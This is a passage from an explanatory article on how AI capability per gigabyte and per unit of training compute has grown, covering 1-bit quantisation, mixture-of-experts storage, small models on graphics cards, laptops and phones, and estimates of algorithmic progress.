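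These models had between 5 and 38 training tokens per parameter, far fewer than current small models. Kumar and colleagues, who optimised training compute instead of memory, found that for a model of fixed size, the best precision rises slowly with training compute. They also warned that training below 4 bits may be a mistake. A possible reason, given in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026), is that some rounding error may remain however long training lasts. The advantage of 1-bit models may therefore shrink or vanish when models are trained on many more tokens per parameter.

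Average loss can also hide damage to stored facts. *Linger and Lose* (2026) repeated the biography experiment with ternary models, whose parameters are −1, 0 or 1. Larger ternary models kept a smaller share of the facts that a 16-bit model could store, although their loss was only slightly higher. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantised small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define.

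### Bonsai 27B

The most extreme compression of a capable model so far is probably Bonsai 27B, which PrismML made from Qwen3.6 27B and released in July 2026. Neurohive's *Bonsai 27B* gives average scores on PrismML's 15 benchmarks for several versions of the model:

| Version | Size | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 54 GB | 85.1 |
| Conventional "4-bit" | 17.6 GB | 85.0 |
| Conventional "2-bit" | 9.4 GB | 72.7 |
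| Ternary Bonsai | 5.9 GB | 80.5 |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 3.9 GB | 76.1 |

The first threefold reduction caused almost no loss, and all the measurable loss came below 4 bits. In the biography experiment, by contrast, rounding to 4 bits destroyed most of the capacity. The results may differ because Allen-Zhu and Li had filled their models with as many facts as they could hold, while most benchmarks test skills and fairly common knowledge. Rounding methods have also improved since then.

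The 1-bit version lost more ability in some areas than in others. By PrismML's own figures, the mathematics score fell from 95.3 to 91.7, while the score for using software tools fell from 80.0 to 66.0 and vision from 72.6 to 59.6. The company says tool use "stays within a few points" of the original, but the 1-bit version scored 14 points lower.

In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026) independently tested the 1-bit model on four sets of programming tasks. On the first attempt, it scored 2.2 to 8.3 percentage points below the original. The drop was proportionally largest on BigCodeBench, from 26.7 to 19.2 per cent. Given 50 attempts, the two models differed by no more than 1.5 points in the share of tasks they solved at least once, so compression had mostly made the model less reliable. With two to four attempts, and tests to pick out a working program, the 1-bit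 model matched the original's first-attempt score.

Such a remedy is unlikely to fix the smaller Bonsai models' weakness in hard mathematics. Sukthanker and Cameron, who work at Microsoft and propose a rival method, found that the 1-bit Bonsai 8B scored 12.6 on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, against 71.2 for the original Qwen3-8B. On MMLU it fell from 73.0 to 57.8. Long reasoning lets small errors accumulate, and the researchers found that very small 2-bit models often never finished their reasoning. With their own 2-bit method, the AIME score fell by 70 per cent at 1.7 billion parameters, 34 per cent at 8 billion and 22 per cent at 14 billion. Size may therefore explain part of why Bonsai 27B does so much better in PrismML's mathematics tests, but those results still need an independent check because Galanti and colleagues tested only programming.

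Going from 16 bits per parameter to 1.125 makes a model 14 times smaller, which is 3.8 doublings. That many doublings would take 13 months at the pace of the densing law and less than eight years at the pace of Moore's law. Developers can't repeat the step, because once a parameter is a single plus or minus, they can save more memory only by letting parameters share codes or by using fewer of them. Quantisation can shift a trend in capability per gigabyte upwards, and the trend will look steeper while developers are adopting it, but it can't sustain exponential growth.

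### Mixture-of-experts models at equal memory

Allen-Zhu and Li also measured how many facts a mixture-of-experts model can store in the same memory as a dense one. They replaced part of each layer in their GPT-2 models with 32 experts and had each token use one, so only 8.8 per cent of the parameters were active. Capacity per total parameter dropped by a factor of 1.3 with 1,000 exposures to each person, and 1.5 with 100. It should have dropped about elevenfold if storage depended only on active parameters.

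With the same memory, the dense model holds about 30 per cent more facts than the mixture of experts, but needs eleven times as much arithmetic per token. The mixture of experts holds almost nine times as many facts as a dense model that uses the same arithmetic per token. These results agree with the finding that total parameters predict factual recall in released models. Replacing dense models with mixtures of experts therefore does not raise the number of facts per gigabyte, and may lower it slightly.

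The experiment covers only facts. Allen-Zhu and Li note that mixture-of-experts models usually perform worse overall than dense models with the same total parameters, and conclude that a lack of storage is probably not the reason. The reason may be how much computation each token gets, which would matter more for reasoning than for recall.

### No known limit for reasoning

The counting argument gives a limit for facts because independent facts have a known size, but nobody knows the size of a skill. Song and Ye trained small models on division in modular arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 139, numbers wrap round to 0 after 138. Half of the possible division problems then contain about 68,000 bits if the answers are treated as random, and by their estimate of capacity a model needs about 87,000 parameters to memorise them. Slightly smaller models learned those problems and also solved the unseen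 half, so they must have found a method that takes less space than a list of answers.

A programmer could write such a method in a few lines, so the smallest model that can divide may be much smaller still. As Morris and colleagues point out in defining memorisation, no general procedure can calculate the shortest description of a dataset. The same difficulty applies to skills. A smallest model must exist for any standard of reasoning, but researchers can only find out how small it is by building smaller models that still meet the standard.

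Extra computation can also substitute for memory, although it can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that pass each token through the same layers several times, which adds computation without adding parameters. Repeated attempts have a similar effect. Galanti and colleagues compared a 7-billion-parameter programming model given eight attempts with a 32-billion-parameter one given a single attempt. The smaller model matched or beat the larger one on three of four test sets and trailed by 0.1 points on the fourth, using less than a quarter of the memory. It needed tests that could identify a correct program. On the hardest set, a compressed version of the smaller model produced no correct program for 57 per cent of the tasks, even in 500 attempts.

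## The best model that fits a fixed laptop, graphics card or phone

Someone who already owns a device mostly wants to know how good a model it can run. Records of the best such model reflect the combined effect of better training, new designs and quantisation, without relying on a curve fitted to small reference models. But they depend on the choice of test and on what counts as fitting on the device.

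### A gaming graphics card

In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a study of models that run on a single gaming graphics card. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost less than $2,500. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson found that these models matched the best models of any size, open or closed, after an average of 6 to 12 months, depending on the test.

They first estimated the largest model that fits, allowing 0.54 bytes per parameter (typical of 4-bit copies), about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens, and about 2 GB of overhead. This gave limits of 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090 that replaced it. The device was therefore not quite constant, and part of the progress came from a card with more memory.

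They then fitted one straight line to the scores of the best small open models over time and another to those of the frontier models. The lag is the average distance between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

On LM Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The other three measures overlap because the Intelligence Index included MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond at the time.

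Somala and Emberson warn that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, as do some individual scores. Microsoft's Phi 4 beat Google's Gemma 2 27B by 71 to 57 on MMLU-Pro and by 57.5 to 36 on GPQA Diamond, but LM Arena voters rated Gemma 2 slightly higher. The voters may have been judging different qualities from those the benchmarks test. Small models were also catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 rating points a year while frontier models gained 80.

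*How far behind are open models?* compares open models of all sizes with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. It finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions are secret. If the same four-month difference between public and private tests applied to models that run on a gaming card, their lag on the three automated measures would rise to 10 to 11 months.

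The size limits are already out of date. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that the cache would then take about 16 GB, leaving room for only 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090. But that estimate assumes an older model design. Qwen3.6 27B needs 1.3 GB of cache for the same number of tokens, and with a cache that small, a model with about 50 billion parameters would fit.

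### Small models in 2026

Epoch AI's newer estimates cover open models of any size. Its *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October 2026. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated the general lag at four months.

For small models, the closest update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the Intelligence Index, matching OpenAI's GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the small model was at most eight months behind it. It may have been further behind the frontier, because another model could have reached 42 before GPT-5 did.

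Qwen3.5 27B matches GPT-5 only on average. It scored 55 to GPT-5's 46 on tasks that require an agent to use tools, but −42 to GPT-5's −10 on AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. A model in the same family with 397 billion parameters scored −30 on AA-Omniscience. These results are consistent with the number of facts a model can recall depending mainly on its size.

Small models kept improving over the summer. Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, within one point of two open models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026). A month earlier, the highest score of any model was 60 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Two newer small models, Qwen4 35B A3B and Inkling 2 Mini, now rank above Qwen3.8 27B in Artificial Analysis' comparison of open models with 4 to 40 billion parameters (*小型开放权重 AI 模型比较(4B-40B)*).

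### A laptop with 128 GB

The MacBook record in *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* keeps memory strictly constant. To qualify, a model had to be available on the date in question, fit in 128 GB at a usable level of quantisation, and produce at least 5 tokens a second. The author picked the best one at five dates:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen2.5 72B | 16 |
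| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The drop in March 2025 breaks the author's rules, because Qwen2.5 72B still ran on the laptop. The list also leaves out QwQ-32B, a dense reasoning model that Alibaba released that month and that would easily have fitted. In Epoch AI's data, which use an older version of the index, QwQ-32B scored 48, against 26 for Qwen2.5 32B and 49 for gpt-oss-20B, the smaller counterpart of gpt-oss-120B. The author links the arrival of sparse (mixture-of-experts) models in August 2025 to the jump from 14 to 33, but much of that gain had probably come five months earlier, from reasoning training.

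These omissions don't affect the first and last scores, which determine the 10.7-month doubling time. At that rate, the score would reach 102 in May 2027, which is impossible because Artificial Analysis calculates the index as a weighted average of test results, so it can't exceed 100. The author's forecast of 75 would require the score to double only every 18 months.

Nobody can now check either forecast on the original scale, because Artificial Analysis has replaced the tests with harder ones. gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 33 to 12 in the site's *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*, and it is 4 on the site's current page for the model. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of model designs, stores the scores from each version separately for this reason.

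The change of tests also shows that a doubling of the score means little. On the version that the MacBook article used, scores rose from gpt-oss-120B to DeepSeek V4 Flash at a rate of one doubling every 17 months. On the current version, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, five times as much as gpt-oss-120B, which came out a year earlier, so the rate is one doubling every five months. The harder tests push the weaker model's score towards zero, which inflates the ratio.

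### The same data at a fixed score

Gigabytes avoid this problem. In August 2025, a score of at least 33 took 63 GB, the size of gpt-oss-120B. By 22 April 2026, Qwen3.6 27B passed that score with 15 GB. The memory needed fell 4.2-fold, or 2.07 halvings, in 8.5 months:

halving time = 8.5 ÷ log₂(63 ÷ 15) ≈ 4.1 months

This is close to the three and a half months of the densing law and about six times as fast as Moore's law. However, other pairs of models give very different rates:

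| Score to reach | Earlier model | Later model | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Llama 3 70B, 40 GB, April 2024 | Gemma 3 27B, 15 GB, March 2025 | 7.5 months |
| 33 | gpt-oss-120B, 63 GB, August 2025 | Qwen3.6 27B, 15 GB, April 2026 | 4 months |
| 47 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 81 GB, April 2026 | Qwen3.8 27B, 15 GB, August 2026 | 7 weeks |

The last row is an inference, because Qwen3.8 27B has scores only on later versions of the index. A commenter in anana_'s forum thread *Qwen3.8 27B scores 52 on Artificial Analysis* says Qwen3.6 27B scored 38 on the version where Qwen3.8 27B scored 52. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the older version, so Qwen3.8 27B would almost certainly have passed 47 on it.

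The apparent acceleration in the table depends too much on the choice of threshold to be reliable. In late April 2026, a score of 46 on the index required 15 GB and a score of 47 required 81 GB, more than five times as much. That one-point difference is well within the error that quantisation introduces.

The four-month figure could also be too long or too short. Qwen3.6 27B scored 13 points above the target of 33, so a smaller model might have reached the target by then, and Qwen3.5 27B, at about the same size, had reached it earlier. Either would make the true halving time shorter. But a model smaller than gpt-oss-120B may already have scored 33 in August 2025, which would make the halving time longer. A proper estimate would track the smallest model that reaches each of many scores, month by month, and test every model at the precision people use to run it.

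### Where the gain came from

The fall from 63 to 15 GB came entirely from cutting the parameters from 117 billion to 27 billion. Quantisation didn't contribute, because both models use about 4.4 bits per parameter.

Sparse design doesn't explain it either, because the later model is the dense one. It needs a quarter of the memory that gpt-oss-120B does, but it reads all 15 GB for every token, more than five times the roughly 2.7 GB that gpt-oss-120B reads. That limits it to 41 tokens a second on the latest MacBook, which reads 614 GB a second.

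Sparse design and quantisation mattered much more for the record at fixed memory. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, four times as many as Llama 3 70B. Halving the bits per parameter, from about 4.6 to 2.3, accounted for a factor of two. The other factor of two came from using more of the laptop's memory, since Llama's 4-bit copy filled only 40 of the 128 GB.

The 2024 laptop always had the unused memory, but a dense model large enough to use it would have run too slowly. The laptop read 400 GB a second, so a dense model of 81 GB would have generated just under 5 tokens a second at best, below the author's limit. DeepSeek V4 Flash activates only 13 billion parameters per token, so it can fill the memory and still run at a reasonable speed.

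Sparse models and 2-bit copies added only one point to the record in May 2026. Without them, it would have been 46 instead of 47, held by the dense Qwen3.6 27B at 4 bits. Most of the improvement since 2024 therefore came from training, including the reasoning training that lets a model write at length before it answers.

Artificial Analysis tested two small models with and without reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra text contributes:

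| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 32 | 39 | 7.1 million | 39 million |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 37 | 42 | 25 million | 98 million |

Gemma 3, the previous generation, had no reasoning mode and scored 10. Google gained 29 points in about a year, and 22 of them remain when reasoning is switched off. Reasoning training may also improve the short answers, so switching reasoning off may not remove all of that training's effect, but longer answers alone can't account for the trend.

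Reasoning settings matter more on harder tests. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives this model 10 points without reasoning, 16 at low effort, 18 at medium and 20 at the highest setting, while the average time per task rises from 13 to 29 minutes. By the MacBook author's measure, changing the setting would count as almost eleven months of progress, though the parameters and the memory they occupy stay the same.

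On a laptop, a higher score takes more time. At 41 tokens a second, Qwen3.5 27B would need about a week to write its answers to the whole index without reasoning and four weeks with it. The size of the model matters less here than how much it writes. On the current index, Qwen3.8 27B produced 128 million tokens and gpt-oss-120B produced 72 million. The dense Qwen3.8 27B also reads more data for each token, so it would read about ten times as much from memory to complete the same tests.

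### Phones

Artificial Analysis began testing phone-sized models in August 2026. A model qualifies if it fits in 8 GB, including the cache for 8,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis tests the same compressed copy that the phone loads, at 4 bits or fewer, so each model's score and size refer to the same copy, unlike in the MacBook record. *Intelligence at pocket scale* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports the average of five tests, which cover using software tools, following instructions, factual knowledge, graduate-level science and competition mathematics.

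The results for an iPhone 17 Pro depend heavily on how long the owner is willing to wait:

| Model | Time for a short answer | Score with 16,000 tokens | Score with a one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.0 seconds | 63 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 21.4 seconds | 63 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B (reasoning) | over 25 seconds | 61 | 14 |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 5.7 seconds | 58 | 47 |

LFM2.5-2.6B uses 2.3 GB of memory, a third of the 6.9 GB that Qwen3.5 9B uses. But its score is high in large part because it often declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Half of the factual test rewards models for not giving wrong answers. When LFM2.5-2.6B failed to answer correctly, it avoided giving a wrong answer 79 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for Nanbeige4.2-3B. On the other four tests alone, Nanbeige4.2-3B and two 9-billion-parameter models would rank above it.

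With a one-minute limit, the mixture-of-experts model LFM2.5-8B-A1B performs best because it activates only about a billion parameters per token. Nanbeige4.2-3B generates 14 tokens a second, or about 850 in a minute, and usually runs out of time before it finishes reasoning. Artificial Analysis' *Mobile Device Benchmark Set Methodology* notes that phones often allow fewer than 4,000 tokens in practice, so even the standard limit of 16,000 is generous. Liquid AI, which makes the LFM models, measures the speeds and memory use, though Artificial Analysis has validated its method.

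These tests are too new to show a trend, but some scores on GPQA Diamond, the science test, can be compared with Epoch AI's data from 2025. Nanbeige4.2-3B scored 67 per cent, about the same as Qwen3-32B in April 2025. Going by the models' names, the parameters needed for that score fell from 32 billion to 3 billion in 16 months, or one halving every four and a half to five months. But Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, which Microsoft released one day after Qwen3-32B, scored slightly higher with 15 billion parameters. Starting from that model gives one halving every seven months. Test procedures also differed, and developers have had years to tune their models to these public questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because the best models were close to the maximum score.

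The best phone-sized model on that test, Qwen3.5 9B without reasoning, scored 79 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score in February 2025, so phones were at most 18 months behind a frontier model in graduate-level science. They were much further behind in factual knowledge. No model on the iPhone got more than 15 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions right, while GPT-5 had got 39 per cent right in 2025.

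### Reading parameters from storage

All these records are for models that fit entirely in working memory. A mixture-of-experts model can run without fitting entirely in memory, because it uses only a few experts for each token. The program keeps the shared parts in memory, leaves the experts on the computer's drive, and reads each one when the router picks it.

In March, Willison (2026) described hobbyists using this method to run a 397-billion-parameter model in 48 GB of memory and a one-trillion-parameter model in 96 GB. One of them ran the smaller model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens a second. *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026), published in July, describes a program that needs only 25 GB of memory to run GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model with 744 billion parameters. The 1.5 TB in the title is the model's size at 16 bits per parameter.

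The programmer explains the arithmetic in *Show HN*. At 4 bits, the shared parts take up 9.9 GB and stay in memory, while the experts take up about 370 GB on the drive. Each expert is about 19 MB. The model has 75 layers of them, and *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* gives eight active experts per layer for its successor. If GLM-5.2 also uses eight, one token requires

75 × 8 × 19 MB ≈ 11.4 GB

of expert data, in line with the programmer's figure of about 11 GB. The drive's speed then sets the limit:

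tokens per second ≤ drive speed ÷ data read per token

A fast drive reads about 7 GB a second, which allows the model to generate 0.6 tokens a second. The programmer's computer generated about 0.1. *GLM 5.2 ds4 gguf* reports about 0.4 on a desktop PC with a 16 GB graphics card, 30 GB of other memory and a fast drive. At that speed, 10,000 tokens of reasoning take about seven hours. If the whole model were held in memory as fast as the latest MacBook's, it could generate up to 29 tokens a second, but the owner would have to buy about 380 GB of that memory during a shortage.

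If memory were the only criterion, this program would have cut the memory needed for GLM-5.2's score from about 380 GB to 25 GB, nearly four halvings, without any change in the model. A trend in what "fits" would then partly measure how much delay users tolerate. The MacBook author's minimum of 5 tokens a second excludes such cases, as does Epoch AI's rule that all parameters must be in the card's own memory. A record needs both a minimum speed and a stated length of text to be comparable with either.

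Better small models can also make it unnecessary to wait for a large model's slow output. Five weeks after Ferreira's report, Qwen3.8 27B came within one point of GLM-5.2 on the Intelligence Index with about 15 GB of parameters. GLM-5.2 should still answer many more questions about rare facts correctly. The slope in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* implies that it would score about 21 percentage points higher on that paper's factual test. At 0.4 tokens a second, it can write a short answer of 20 tokens in less than a minute once it has processed the question.

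## Capability per unit of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It largely determines who can afford to build a model, but it has no direct effect on where the model can run, because users download it already trained. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen for as long as researchers have measured it. They call this decline algorithmic progress, though much of it may come from better data.

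### How researchers estimate the rate

The usual method is to collect models of many sizes and dates and fit an equation that relates loss to both compute and date. In a simple version,

L = E + k × (C × G^t)^(−κ)

where L is the loss, C the training compute and t the date in years. E is a floor that no amount of training can get below, and k and κ are fitted constants. G is the yearly improvement in methods. If G is 3, one operation this year does the work of three last year, so a developer can reach the same loss with a third of the compute.

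The halving time T, in months, follows from G:

G = 2^(12 ÷ T)

If the compute needed to train a model to a given capability halves every 8 months, it falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. Moore's law, with a doubling time of 24 months, gives a factor of 1.4 a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds the 2.8 to 3 and gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100s to train in 2022 but would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024.

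### The early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured how far the compute needed to train an image recognition model had fallen. They trained newer models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had (Ho et al., 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). The compute required had halved every 16 months, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

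Ho and colleagues then made the best-known estimate for language models, using the equation method on models from 2012 to 2023. They found a halving time of about 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The difference compounds, so over ten years a halving every 14 months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 380, and a halving every 5 months by a factor of 17 million. They also found that larger training runs had contributed more to the improvement in language models than better methods had.

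### Compute and date rise together

The interval is wide largely because developers train models with more compute every year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A model from 2023 therefore differs from one from 2020 in both its methods and its compute, which makes it hard to estimate by regression how much each contributed to the gain in capability.

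The equation shows how much this matters. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses a value of 0.063 for κ. With that value, compute growing fivefold and methods improving threefold, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by 16 per cent a year. But the same 16 per cent would also fit these combinations:

| κ | Yearly improvement in methods (G) | Halving time |
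|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 6.1 | 5 months |
| 0.063 | 3.0 | 8 months |
| 0.080 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| 0.106 | 1.0 | none |

If all developers grew their training runs at exactly the same pace, no amount of data could distinguish these cases. Researchers can tell them apart only by using models that depart from the pattern, such as small ones trained recently. Many such models were trained after 2018, so the method can work in principle, but compute and date are still so strongly correlated that the answer is very uncertain.

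### Gains that grow with scale

Experiments avoid this problem, because a researcher can remove one innovation from a modern model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) did this with small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, whereas Ho and colleagues' rate implies a 22,000-fold gain over about the same decade.

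Most of the missing gain turned out to depend on the size of the training run. Until 2017 most language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token after another and carry a summary forward. Nearly all current models are descendants of the transformer, which can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at several sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. If the exponents are κ₁ for the old design and κ₂ for the new one, and the floor is the same, the compute saved by switching is proportional to

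C^(κ₂/κ₁ − 1)

so the saving keeps growing with C for as long as κ₂ is the larger.

For training runs of the size that leading developers used in 2023, the researchers estimate a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Innovations that help equally at every size contribute a factor of 2.6. Another factor of 3.7 comes from rebalancing model size and training text, after DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. The remaining factor of about 350 comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which accounts for 72 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may be only 20-fold. Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, so a researcher with a small fixed budget may have gained less from better methods than from better chips.

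The Ho and Gundlach estimates measure somewhat different things. A company that trains at the 2023 scale does get the full 3,360-fold saving in compute over an LSTM, but that saving came mostly from a single design change, which became more valuable as training runs grew. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), gives a hypothetical case in which the transformer is ten times more of an improvement at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, and nobody invents anything in between. The usual calculation would still show methods improving tenfold over seven years, or 39 per cent a year. Byrnes therefore regards the eight-month halving time as mostly an artefact of the method. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, has since accepted the main point about scale, with some smaller reservations about Gundlach and colleagues' work.

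Scale dependence can inflate an estimate of progress a great deal over a decade in which compute grew many thousandfold, but much less from one year's model to the next. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, imagines a company that trains with three times as much compute as the year before and finds that its old methods would have needed another factor of three to match the result. If it had tested the new methods at the old scale, it might have found a gain of 2.5. These numbers are invented, and Davidson asks AI companies to publish real ones.

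### Better designs or better data?

Byrnes also thinks that estimates of algorithmic progress mix several kinds of improvement that have different limits. Apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, Byrnes credits changes to the learning method itself with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. The largest of these gains, a factor of two or three, came from the mixture-of-experts design.

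The rest of the disagreement is about engineering and data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes calculates that this implies at least a 3,000-fold gain over the years Amodei has worked on transformers, even if progress was slower at first. He suspects that part of this gain is counted twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' theoretical speed. It buys more chips, has trouble connecting them, and drops to 40 per cent. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60. They have made the hardware 1.5 times as productive, but an outsider comparing this year with last sees more compute at the same efficiency, and has already counted the gain under hardware. Such gains are also limited, because no chip can exceed its theoretical speed. Byrnes has never trained a language model, and concedes that Amodei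 knows far more about the subject.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open model by the programmer Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and that training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. The cost halved every nine months, which is close to Ho and colleagues' rate but includes the effect of cheaper hardware. Byrnes roughly divides the 600-fold fall into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering and 5 from better learning methods. The halving time is nearly 13 months without the hardware factor, and three years for the learning methods alone.

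The factor of 8 for data was a guess, but a later experiment found a similar factor. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss can't be compared fairly between models trained on different text. With 10^19 training operations, the newer text improved results as much as using 12.0 times the compute would have, and the newer recipes as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they gave a 44-fold gain in six years, which means the compute needed for a given capability halved every 13 months.

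These results may not carry over to large models. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, while large ones can still benefit from a lot of mediocre text. They also think compute savings understate the value of better designs, many of which made enormous training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits. If the data matter as much as the experiment suggests, the future rate of progress depends on whether developers can keep finding or generating better text, which is hard to predict by extrapolating a curve.

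### Catching up with an existing capability

Once somebody has reached a new level of capability, later developers can often match it with a small fraction of the compute, and the compute needed can fall faster than all these estimates suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) identified models that matched an earlier leading model using less compute. The reductions ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The researchers considered this method unreliable and put it in an appendix.

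The main result of another analysis is an estimate of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. It combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for models from March 2023 to September 2025. For each of a dozen scores, it drew a line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that score. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median and about 60-fold a year in a weighted average, equivalent to halving every three months and every two months. Rates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The analysis's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

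Some of that spread comes from inefficient models at the start of a line. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, and methods probably didn't improve that much in a week. But excluding Grok 3 and the similarly large Llama 3.1 405B only lowered the weighted average from 57 to 44, and the median stayed at 16.

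A pair of Alibaba models shows how such rates arise. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Qwen2.5-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.9 × 10^24 operations. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released just over seven months later, uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token and trained on 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.1 × 10^23 operations. With reasoning switched on, the newer model did better on most tests despite using one-eleventh of the training compute, a rate of one halving every two months.

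But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on the answers of larger Qwen3 models, and the calculation leaves out the compute that went into those larger models. The newer model also writes much longer answers, so some of the computation has moved from training to use. Developers also had another seven months to tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Except perhaps for the benchmark tuning, none of this matters much for estimating how soon many companies will be able to build a given capability, because later developers will have stronger models to learn from. It matters a great deal for the leading developers, who have no stronger model to copy.

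For them, the relevant quantity is how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's best result. Measuring this directly would mean paying for a large training run with outdated methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller runs.

| Estimate | Period | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
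| Ho and colleagues (2024), language | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at the scale of 2023 | about ten years | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 operations | about ten years | 1.3-fold | 28 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 2019–2025 | 1.2-fold | 38 months |
| Catching up, median | 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
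| Catching up, weighted average | 2023–2025 | about 60-fold | 2 months |

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders have had to rely on estimated compute and public scores because the leading companies rarely publish better data. In November 2026 OpenAI released part of its internal record. The record covers OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from the company's own code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that companies should use pretraining loss as a shared measure of progress and could base common safety standards on it.

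The chart gives log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Between GPT-3.5 and that model, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

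Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 with other ways of fitting the trend, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

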